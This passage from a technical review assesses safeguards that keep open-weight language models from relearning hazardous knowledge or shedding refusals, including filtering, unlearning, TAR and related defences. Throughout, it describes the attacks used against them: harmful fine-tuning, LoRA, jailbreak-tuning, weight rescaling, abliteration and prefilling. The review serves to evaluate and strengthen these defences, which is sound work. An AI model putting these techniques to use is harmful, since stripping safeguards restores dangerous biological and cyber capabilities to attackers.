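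2. The challenger publishes the reparameterised weights and an editing task.
3. An authorised editor, who knows the key, makes the cheapest edit that does the task.
4. The attacker, who does not know the key, picks an edit from a permitted family, at a cost of at most B.
5. The attacker wins if the edited model's score on the task is at least τ.

The permitted family of edits matters most in this definition, because a proof for one family gives no protection against an attacker who uses another. A family might contain only edits that strengthen or weaken single hidden units, or only edits to single attention heads. The game also does not separately require the edited model to stay good at everything else, so the score has to account for that.

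Choi proves a result for the two-layer linear model. Suppose the model has d hidden units and the useful edit multiplies unit i by 1 + eᵢ. This edit is a diagonal matrix E with entries e₁ to e_d. The key is a random rotation R, and the developer publishes RV and URᵀ. The same edit in the published coordinates is M = RERᵀ, which usually has no zero entries.

The attacker may use only a diagonal matrix H, which captures a share 1 − ‖M − H‖² / ‖M‖² of the edit, where ‖M‖² is the sum of M's squared entries. His best choice is to copy M's diagonal, and the share is then the fraction of ‖M‖² that lies on the diagonal. If the eᵢ sum to zero, this share averages 2/(d + 2).

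To prove this, take one row of R, which is a random vector (r₁, …, r_d) of length 1. The corresponding diagonal entry of M is m = r₁²e₁ + … + r_d²e_d. Let p be the average of rᵢ⁴, and let q be the average of rᵢ²rₖ² for two different positions i and k.

- Rotating positions i and k by 45 degrees does not change how the vector is distributed, so the average of ((rᵢ + rₖ)/√2)⁴ is also p. Expanding it gives p = (2p + 6q)/4, and hence p = 3q.
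- The squares of the entries sum to 1. Squaring that sum and averaging gives dp + d(d − 1)q = 1. With p = 3q, this gives q = 1/(d(d + 2)).
- The average of m² is p times the sum of the eᵢ², plus q times the sum of all products eᵢeₖ with i and k different. Because the eᵢ sum to zero, those products sum to minus the sum of the eᵢ². The average of m² is therefore (p − q) times the sum of the eᵢ², or 2/(d(d + 2)) times it.
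- M has d diagonal entries, so together they average 2/(d + 2) times the sum of the eᵢ². A rotation preserves the sum of squares, so that sum equals ‖M‖², which completes the proof.

With 4,096 hidden units, the attacker captures 2/4,098 of the edit on average, or about 0.05 per cent. The condition that the eᵢ sum to zero excludes edits that scale every unit equally, which no rotation can hide. Switching off a single unit includes a little of this uniform scaling, so the attacker captures slightly more of that edit, 3/(d + 2) or about 0.07 per cent.

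The theorem requires the hidden layer to be linear. In an ordinary MLP layer, a rotation would mix the units before ReLU acts on them, which would change the output. Choi suggests using rotations inside individual attention heads instead, but a head often has only 128 dimensions, for which the same formula gives 1.5 per cent. Choi also considers edits confined to single heads. If the key could mix H heads freely, such an edit would capture about 1/H of the target. But real heads attend to different parts of the text, so a key that mixes them would generally change the model's outputs.

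### Why LoRA escapes

Few attackers would restrict themselves to diagonal edits when LoRA is available. Suppose that a LoRA update BA, in which B has eight columns and A has eight rows, would remove the model's refusals in the original coordinates. A change of basis multiplies the weight matrix by invertible matrices S on the left and T on the right, so the required update becomes

S(BA)T = (SB)(AT).

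SB still has eight columns and AT still has eight rows. Choi finds that secret coordinates break the update's locality but leave its rank, the number of independent directions in it, unchanged. An attacker without the key can make the same edit with the same number of parameters. In Choi's experiments, low-rank attacks recovered the hidden edit once their rank reached that of the edit.

A rotation does not slow full fine-tuning either. P is the identity matrix for a rotation, by the rule from the start of the section, so plain gradient descent takes the same path with or without the key. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale each weight's step separately, may behave somewhat differently in the new coordinates, but the theorem is no reason to expect them to fail.

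Choi also considers keys that stretch some directions, as S did in the two-output model. These keys can slow an optimiser even when the required edit is simple. Their protection depends on the attacker's optimiser, precision and number of steps. As with SpecDef, an attacker can undo the stretching without recovering the key.

### Slowing only harmful training

SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*, a follow-up that Rosati and others posted in July 2026, instead targets particular kinds of data. Rosati and colleagues write in their October paper that the July method's guarantees hold under specified assumptions about the attack.

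A finite-sample guarantee accounts for the limited number of harmful examples a developer can test. It typically states that, with high probability, a quantity measured on n examples is close to its value over the whole distribution. The margin of error usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many examples. The guarantee applies to an attacker whose data come from the same distribution. It needs further assumptions to cover an attacker who draws examples of the same skill from a different distribution, or who rescales the weights before training.

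Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, also singles out harmful data. The developer trains the weights further before release, so BECON doesn't preserve the model's outputs exactly. This training is meant to move the weights to a plateau, where the loss on harmful data is high but nearly flat, so that an attacker who fine-tunes on that data gets only small gradients.

Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss. The formulas behind SpecDef don't provide such a bound. They assume that the attacker uses plain gradient descent, that the loss has a global minimum, and that its curvature everywhere lies between two positive numbers, σ_min and σ_max. Their proof covers learning rates below 2/σ_max.

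A simpler version of the argument shows why both flatness and curvature matter. A loss that curves upwards everywhere lies above its tangent, so one step at learning rate η can lower it by at most η times the squared length of the gradient. If that length never exceeds G, lowering the loss by Δ takes at least Δ/(ηG²) steps. Since η is below 2/σ_max,

steps > Δ · σ_max / (2G²).

With Δ = 1 and σ_max = 100, the attacker needs more than 5,000 steps if G = 0.1, but the bound drops to 50 if G = 1. Raising the curvature alone therefore does little to slow the attacker while the harmful gradient stays large, as happened with output 1.

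The bound's weakness is that G has to hold along the attacker's whole path. BECON flattens the harmful loss only near the released weights. During training, it takes one trial step of fixed length ρ in the direction that lowers the harmful loss fastest, and penalises any drop in that loss. For small ρ, the drop is about ρ times the length of the gradient, so the penalty shrinks the gradient. The loss may still be steep beyond the flat region, in which case the theorem guarantees no further delay once an attacker gets there.

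The curvature assumption also fails for ordinary networks. In a ReLU network, rescaling a hidden unit as in the toy model leaves the loss unchanged. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero at a minimum of the loss, so σ_min cannot be positive. The theorem can guide the design of a defence, but it does not guarantee a number of steps for a released language model.

BECON is also meant to raise the condition number. Computing a large model's Hessian is impractical, so Nguyen and colleagues split each batch of harmful examples into groups and use the squared length of each group's average gradient as a rough measure of curvature. Training increases the largest of these values and decreases the smallest. This conflicts with the plateau penalty, which is meant to shrink the gradient of the whole batch. Both can succeed only if the groups' gradients largely cancel each other out, and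 an attacker might then make faster progress by training on one group at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues tested BECON against attackers who fine-tune open weights on purely harmful data, customers of a fine-tuning service who slip harmful examples into their data, and people who try to restore unlearned knowledge. They report that BECON strongly resisted all three and left the model's general ability and capacity for harmless fine-tuning "largely" intact. This makes BECON more useful than SpecDef to a hospital that wants to adapt a model.

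A developer should still test BECON against attackers who reparameterise the model first, because rescaling the weights changes both the length of the gradient and the condition number. In the two-output model, choosing S raised the largest curvature from about 2 to about 10,000, and an attacker can undo this by multiplying by S⁻¹.

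## Whether removing harmful knowledge can certify resistance

SpecDef and secret coordinates are meant to make a model's harmful knowledge slow to extract, but they leave it in the released weights, so anyone who undoes the protection gets all of it. A developer could instead release a model that never had the knowledge. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls this kind of safeguard uniquely durable, because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned.

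The argument for removing harmful knowledge is that most safety training leaves it in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, so a little more training brings them back. A model trained without the relevant text has no such abilities to recover, so an attacker has to find material and teach it the subject. Refusals also matter less. EleutherAI, the group that led the research, points out in its summary, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is of little help even if it never refuses.

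A University of Oxford announcement (2025) quoted co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is a much stronger claim than saying that the model resisted the attacks its developers tried.

### Training without the harmful text

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the training text. They wanted to remove the knowledge tested by WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice biology questions used to evaluate SpecDef. These questions cover harmless background knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

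They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from papers on the unwanted topics. Their strong filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 per cent in a final phase that used more scientific text. Their weak filter was the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used a small classifier to review the flagged documents and restored many of them. They repeated some of the remaining text for the filtered models so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering would have added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

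| Model | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Without guessable questions | Without seeing the options together | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing scores 25 per cent on all of these tests, but a model can do better on WMDP-Bio by exploiting the answer options. Three other models all answered the same 405 of its 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question, and the second column of scores leaves those out. For the third column, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models scored about as well as chance. They lost little or no general knowledge.

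O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the unwanted topics, going through the papers twice for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran the attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered model's score. Circuit breaking, a rival safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, soon failed. It failed even when the attacker trained on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which did not raise the filtered models' scores at all.

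The attack took 34 card-hours (17 hours on two graphics cards), about 0.2 per cent of the time needed to train one of the models. O'Brien and colleagues think the training data may be a bigger obstacle, because WMDP's creators spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

The number of steps also depends heavily on the attack. In the relearning experiment described in the last section, Rosati and colleagues raised a filtered model's score above 60 per cent in an average of 126 steps, with a learning rate only slightly higher than O'Brien and colleagues used. Rosati's team trained the model on WMDP-Bio questions instead of papers, so it could learn both the biology and how to answer this kind of test.

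### Unlearning and suppression

Unlearning starts with a model that already has the harmful knowledge and trains it to perform badly on that subject. One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal vectors towards a random direction on harmful text and penalizes changes to them on other text. The facts may remain in the weights even though the model can no longer use them.

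The comparison with SpecDef showed that an attacker can reverse unlearning within a few dozen steps at the right learning rate. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that training on a few relevant examples fully restored the forgotten knowledge. Training on biology examples also restored knowledge of hacking. Biology examples do not teach hacking, so the unlearning had probably blocked access to both subjects in a similar way without erasing either.

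A developer can also suppress a subject during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to bring the model's loss on such papers down to an unfiltered model's.

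With the largest model, the attacker needed 0.10 million tokens after filtering alone, 0.15 million after filtering and RMU, and 2.09 million after filtering and suppression. These amounts would be about 16, 24 and 335 papers if the papers were as long as those in the WMDP set. Adding suppression to filtering meant the attacker needed about 20 times as much text, but 335 papers are still not many. The model may also have lowered its loss partly by picking up the style of medical papers, so reaching the target does not prove that it had learned their medical content.

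O'Brien and colleagues also tried supplementing filtering with false biology documents in the final training phase, but found no convincing benefit. On several tests, the false documents raised the filtered models' scores.

### Hitting time, certificates and mutual information

All these step counts come from particular attacks, and a better attacker may need fewer. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues ask whether removing the harmful knowledge would let a developer prove a minimum number of steps.

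They define the hitting time of an attack A on released weights θ as

τ(θ; A) = the first step t at which the average loss is at most ε.

The average is over the attack's random choices, such as the order of its examples, and ε is the loss at which the attack counts as successful. If the loss never reaches ε, the hitting time is infinite. A includes the optimiser, the learning rate and the choice of weights to train.

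A resistance certificate is a lower bound on the hitting time. The developer measures some quantity γ of the released model and has a formula B for which

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A)

for every model in a stated class and every attack in a stated family. If B gives 5,000, no permitted attack can succeed in fewer than 5,000 updates. The family has to include whatever attackers can cheaply do. The bound counts only training updates, so a certificate about money would have to add the cost of any preparation.

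Mutual information is a natural candidate for γ. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y in bits, and H(Y | Z) is the average uncertainty that remains once Z is known. Suppose Y is the right answer to a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely, and Z is the model's answer. If the model is always right, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it is right three-quarters of the time, both when the right answer is yes and when it is no, the mutual information is 0.19 bits. If its answer is unrelated to the right one, the mutual information is zero, and nobody can use Z to predict Y better than chance.

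Filtering and unlearning need different versions of this measure. For filtering, Rosati and colleagues use the mutual information between a randomly drawn harmful dataset and the trained weights. This mutual information is exactly zero if the developer removes the whole dataset and draws the safe data independently. But it covers only that dataset, and the model may have learned closely related things from safe text. For unlearning, they use the information that the model's internal vectors carry about the right answers.

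### Learning in one step from no information

The central example is a model with a single parameter, a. The input X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the correct answer Y equals X, and the model outputs aX. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about Y.

An attacker now trains it on any example of the task. Because X² = 1, the loss is

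½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)².

Its slope is a − 1, which is −1 at the start. One step of gradient descent at a learning rate of 1 moves a from 0 to 1. The model then outputs X, which is always right, and the loss is zero.

The same example applies to filtering. The developer adds a second parameter for a useful skill and trains it on safe data. No harmful example has affected either parameter, so the weights hold no information about the harmful dataset. The attack changes only the parameter a and leaves the useful skill intact.

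Therefore, if a formula covers models and attacks like these and calculates a minimum number of steps from mutual information alone, that minimum must be at most 1 when the mutual information is zero. Any attack on a model that does not yet do the task needs at least one step anyway, so the certificate is worthless.

In a small experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a small pretrained language model, to tell two kinds of news story apart. Starting from random weights, the model had not reached the target after 1,000 updates. Starting from the pretrained weights, with no earlier practice on this task, it took about 75. A copy that had learned the task and then partly unlearned it took about 252. The pretrained model learned quickly because its general knowledge of language helped, although its original training text may have included some news. The task may be trivial, since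 the input already contains the answer. Dangerous biology is harder, but a filtered model that has read ordinary biology may still start with much of the knowledge it needs to learn it.

Mutual information can also be high when relearning is no faster. Suppose a model outputs one number θ, which starts at 0. It trains with a learning rate of 0.1 on one harmful example, whose answer is +1 or −1, and then on 50 safe examples, whose answers are all 0. The first step moves θ to 0.1 or −0.1, and each safe example shrinks it by a tenth, leaving it at about ±0.0005. The sign still reveals the harmful answer, so the weights hold the full bit. But an attacker who retrains the model at the same rate needs 19 steps to reach a loss of 0.01, the same number as for a model that never trained on the harmful example.

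### Why rescaling rules out a wider class of certificates

A developer might exclude such toy models and seek a certificate only for real transformers. Rosati and colleagues address this case with a second argument, based on function-preserving reparameterisation. As explained in the last section, multiplying a model's query weights by some number and dividing its key weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged but can change how fast the model trains.

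Reversibly rescaling a model does not add or remove information. A certificate based only on information must therefore give the same number for every rescaled version, so that number cannot exceed the shortest hitting time among them. The shortest time could still be long, but the information measure cannot show whether it is.

In the BERT-Tiny experiment, Rosati and colleagues multiplied the query weights of one partly unlearned copy by 32 and divided the key weights by 32. The attack then took 25 updates instead of 280. They tried this with only one random seed.

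In another experiment, they built a classifier for four kinds of news story on top of a frozen language model, then set one of its matrices to zero so that its internal vector was the same for every story. Retraining that matrix took a median of one update to reach 70 per cent accuracy. When they also multiplied a neighbouring matrix by 0.02, retraining took 306 updates, but raising the learning rate by a factor of 2,500 would restore the original speed. The neighbouring layers had learned the news task before release, so the experiment is closer to unlearning that blocks one layer than to filtering.

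### The test on the Deep Ignorance models

The last section described the rescaling of the unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model from *Deep Ignorance*. Rosati and colleagues also rescaled the version with the strong filter. They held back 100 of the WMDP-Bio questions and fine-tuned all the weights for one pass over the rest, which took 293 updates. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights down the slope of the loss on a few examples at a time. They ran each version with three seeds, which changed only the order of the questions.

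| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Training accuracy | Accuracy on the 100 held-out questions | Median updates to 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% ± 1.8 | 60.0% ± 2.2 | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% ± 7.6 | 42.7% ± 5.4 | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% ± 5.0 | 45.3% ± 4.1 | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% ± 4.4 | 54.0% ± 5.0 | 125 |

Rescaling removed the filtered model's entire disadvantage on the training questions and closed 8.7 points of a 14.7-point gap on the held-out questions. It needs no data or training, so any attacker can do it.

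In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance found by O'Brien and colleagues "simply artifacts" of how the weights were written. Their experiment does not support so broad a claim. They did not repeat the attack with 10,000 steps on scientific papers, and they sped up only the filtered model. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model, and the unfiltered model might then be ahead again.

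Plain SGD at one learning rate is also a weak attack. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tried several optimisers on unlearned models and found that, in its setting, SGD recovered none of the removed knowledge while other optimisers recovered some. An attacker would more likely use AdamW, which may respond differently to rescaling.

The held-out scores are hard to interpret as a measure of biology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on WMDP-Bio, slightly more than the unscaled filtered model scored after the attack. In their tests, the unfiltered model scored 52.8 per cent before any fine-tuning. If the two teams scored the questions similarly, the slowed version lost accuracy during the attack, so the rescaling may have destabilised its training as well as slowing it. Differences of a few points are weak evidence with only 100 held-out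 questions and three seeds.

The mathematics does support the narrower claim at the end of the October paper, that information at release cannot certify resistance by itself, but filtering and unlearning may still slow attackers down. A developer who wants a guarantee has to add assumptions about how the attacker trains.

### The practical value of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the October paper. However, in an autumn post that does not mention that paper, O'Brien (2026) wrote that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models and that *Deep Ignorance* may have painted "a too rosy picture". Attackers can fine-tune on relevant data or put it in the prompt.

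The original experiments had already shown the second problem. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a model could answer from a paper's abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models performed nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

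O'Brien now thinks that he and his colleagues were wrong in 2025 to believe this weakness mattered little, and that they were judging by the chatbots of the time. They had reasoned that a person who could find the right paper could simply read it. But O'Brien can write code himself and still gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. An attacker might likewise supply the papers and have the model do the work.

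Filtering also works better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested 1.7-billion-parameter models that another team had trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. These models resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than unfiltered ones and were easier to mislead with prompts full of harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no special knowledge. Developers therefore cannot rely on filtering to keep a model refusing harmful requests.

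Filtering is still among the best safeguards against accidents and against attackers who have little data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to 3 billion parameters worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins.

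Developers have begun to filter the training data of leading models too. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on Reuters reporting, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept its general programming skills. In the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor. These scores are for the model before any attacker has fine-tuned it or given it a hacking manual.

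## Testing safeguards that have no proof

Filtering and unlearning have no proven minimum number of attack steps, and neither do most other safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Designers test these safeguards by attacking the protected model themselves and reporting the results. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, cite an observation by Casper and colleagues that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other researchers attacked the same kind of safeguard, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

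### The test procedure

A test should estimate the worst result that an attacker can achieve within his budget. Let θ be the released weights and a(θ) the weights after an attack a. If H measures harmfulness and U measures general ability, the worst result is

the maximum of H(a(θ)) over all attacks with cost(a) ≤ B and U(a(θ)) ≥ 0.9 · U(θ).

B is the budget, and 0.9 is the limit that Hossain and colleagues use. Nobody can try every attack, so the highest harmfulness a tester finds may be well below the true maximum. The tester can narrow the gap in five ways:

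1. Fix the attacker's budget before testing, in money and training examples as well as steps.
2. Vary the method of attack and search over its settings, especially the learning rate. In the SpecDef experiment, TAR seemed strong at one rate and soon failed at others.
3. Count an attack as successful only if the model stays useful.
4. Repeat each attack with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples.
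5. Report the strongest attack and its cost, next to the result of the same attack on an unprotected model.

Repeating each attack matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. If an attack works in a share p of runs, the chance that at least one of n runs works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 20 per cent, a tester who runs the attack once will probably see it fail, but one who runs it five times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. Five failures in a row are still compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with an attack that works in up to 45 per cent of runs.

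### TAR and its simulated attackers

The history of TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) shows why each of these steps is needed. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) aimed to build a model that would still lack dangerous knowledge after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. It assumed an attacker with full access to the weights but much less computing power than it took to train the model, and it excluded attacks that use only prompts.

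TAR begins with an unlearning step much like RMU, described in the last section. It then trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated attackers. In each round, TAR fine-tunes the current weights θ on an attacker's data for up to 64 steps, which gives θ + Δ. It measures how the attacked model handles a fresh batch of harmful text, then changes θ to make that result worse for the attacker. A second term in the loss preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text.

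Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a 64-step attack takes too much memory and time. TAR therefore treats Δ as a constant, computes the gradient at θ + Δ, and applies it to θ.

The results depended on how Tamirisa and colleagues defined "worse for the attacker". When they trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to make the loss spike in the first few steps, but the attack soon recovered. Maximising entropy worked better, which means training the attacked model to treat every possible next token as about equally likely.

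The biosecurity version was tested against 26 attacks, and the chemical security and cybersecurity versions against 24 each. The attacks differed in optimiser, learning rate, batch size and training data, and some used LoRA. Each ran for 500 training steps, with three seeds. The table compares TAR with RMU by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Subject | Unprotected | RMU, average after attacks | TAR before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected and with TAR |
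|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These averages are a large improvement on RMU, but an average can hide a broken safeguard. The biosecurity figure of 35.2 per cent could come from 21 attacks that achieved nothing and five that raised the score to 65 per cent, and a real attacker would use one of those five. Tamirisa and colleagues published the results for each attack, and they acknowledge that TAR resisted LoRA, and some learning rates not used in its training, inconsistently.

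One side experiment is more informative than the averages. An attack that combined harmless and harmful text had broken early versions of TAR, so TAR's developers added a 64-step version of that attack to the simulated attacks. This reduced the biosecurity score after the attack from 58.7 to 29.7 per cent. They conclude that a developer can patch specific weaknesses. But a model can't be patched in advance against an attack invented after its release, so 58.7 per cent is the better guide to what such an attack might achieve.

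Tamirisa and colleagues also corrected two mistakes after first publishing the paper. The text they had used to preserve harmless abilities contained a lot of the forbidden material, which left the model open to attacks through prompts. A software library had also replaced their random seeds with a default one, so the test attacks presented the data in orders already used in TAR's training. After they corrected the seeding error, TAR still resisted nearly all the attacks for 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the result depended on the order of the data.

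TAR can also harm honest users. Where it kept the dangerous knowledge out, the attacked model lost general ability too. This suits a defender, but a hospital could ruin its own model by fine-tuning it on data that happened to include some of the forbidden biology. Fine-tuning on economics texts did work, raising the biosecurity model's economics score from 59.7 to 64.7 per cent.

### Reruns, wider searches and longer attacks

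Qi, Wei and colleagues prompted the correction about data order with *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They tested TAR, when its designers still claimed resistance to 5,000 steps and 28 attackers, and RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful text into noise. They used only the kinds of attack that the designers had said their safeguards could withstand.

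Researchers tested RepNoise with its designers' own model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples. They ran the attack five times at each learning rate. At two of the rates, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as an attacked model with no safeguard. Without shuffling, they reproduced the original, reassuring result. Attacks with new random seeds also defeated TAR. Small changes to the training software, the attack's settings or the format of the test prompts could also reverse a conclusion.

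Hossain and colleagues turned this kind of check into a standard test. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings. They discarded any result where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and reported the most harmful of the remaining models. Their harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far an answer complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing the answer is.

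For each model, at least one attack raised the score above 0.74. The most effective was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model on harmful examples written in the style of prompts that get around refusals. It averaged 0.84 and was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. Full fine-tuning on plain harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker gains little by using jailbreak-tuning instead. In a smaller trial, LoRA with 64 examples raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, so a model's size alone does not protect it.

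The usefulness limit greatly changed some results. When Hossain and colleagues dropped it and looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, full fine-tuning reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. A model weakened this much may agree to any request but give a criminal little useful help.

TAR was the only one of the five published safeguards to lower the worst result noticeably, by 0.12. But the TAR model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45 per cent for the unprotected model, although 8 points of that difference came from failure to follow the answer format. Because the limit is relative to each model's own starting score, an attacked TAR model needed only about 16 per cent to count as useful. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore be due to the model's lower general ability. A tester should also compare the attacked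 model with the original, unprotected one.

Hossain and colleagues then weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2 per cent harmful data, and tuned two safeguards against it. Tuning one of them, Booster, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with every version of both safeguards. A designer who tested only against the weak attack could have reported a near-perfect defence. These results cover only safeguards that make a model refuse, not filtered models such as those of O'Brien and colleagues.

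An attacker can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 recent safeguards and found that each assumes a limited attacker. Some protect a model only against weight changes up to a certain size, and others only against a short simulated attack. The safeguards have no way to maintain protection once training moves the weights beyond that range.

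They built six of the safeguards into each of four models and attacked them with LoRA fine-tuning on 9,000 harmful examples. They ran each attack at three learning rates, for 3,375 steps each time. All 72 runs left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected one at 0.528.

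The count of 72 out of 72 is less decisive than it sounds, because the smallest rise was only 0.022. A safeguard called VAA kept the harmfulness of one model, Zephyr, at or below 0.069 throughout, but the protected model started with much less general ability than the unprotected one (0.425 compared with 0.664). In another run on Zephyr, with a safeguard called CTRAP, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while general ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. This 13 per cent loss means the attack would narrowly fail under a 10 per cent limit on lost ability, if the two ability tests are comparable. Each run used a single seed.

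Zloczower and colleagues deliberately used the same attack on every safeguard and varied only its length. A determined opponent would design an attack around a safeguard's particular weakness, so these results underestimate what such an opponent could do.

### Attacks without training

All of these tests assume that the attacker trains the model, but a model that refuses to share its knowledge still has it, and an attacker may be able to extract it without training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two known methods of doing this. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress an internal signal linked to refusing. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

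They applied both attacks to TAR and SEAM, a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Prefilling alone had a modest effect on models with 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often abliteration made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer harmful requests from three standard collections. For the "one setting" column, they first picked the setting that worked best on separate prompts.

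| Requests | Safeguard | No attack | One setting | Best of 96 settings for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

Where the last column has two figures, Kuo and colleagues give both for the same measurement, so the results for TAR are less certain than those for SEAM. The last column also overstates the attacker's success, because it counts a request as answered if any of 96 edited models answers it, and someone who does not know the subject may be unable to tell which of the 96 answers to trust. The "one setting" column is closer to what an attacker would get from a single edited model, and SEAM still does badly there on two of the three collections.

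The edited models also stay useful. SEAM's MMLU score fell only from 63.0 to 61.5 per cent after abliteration. TAR did better than SEAM on most of these measures, even though Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps instead of 64. But TAR's MMLU score was just 47.4 per cent before the attack, compared with 68.0 per cent for the unprotected model.

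*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that testing only against fine-tuning is incomplete, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

In the same paper, Kuo and colleagues propose a defence, Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). It works much like TAR, but the attack it simulates during training is abliteration. In each round, the software abliterates the current model and then changes the weights so that the abliterated version becomes worse at producing harmful answers. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with requests from BeaverTails:

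| Protection | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone gave no protection against fine-tuning, and even with the combination, the model answered 43 per cent of harmful requests after one attack and 67 per cent after the other. ART alone also made a smaller model, Gemma3-1B-IT, refuse 11 per cent of harmless requests, up from none.

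TAR's figure was 83 per cent in this experiment but 26 per cent in the earlier one. Both experiments used the same base model, attack and source of requests, but the training set-up differed. Because two versions of one safeguard can vary this much, a result for one published model is weak evidence about the method in general. Kuo and colleagues also tested ART mainly against the attack it trains on, as in the first tests of TAR, and do not present ART as a complete solution.

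### A gate that blocks every harmful gradient

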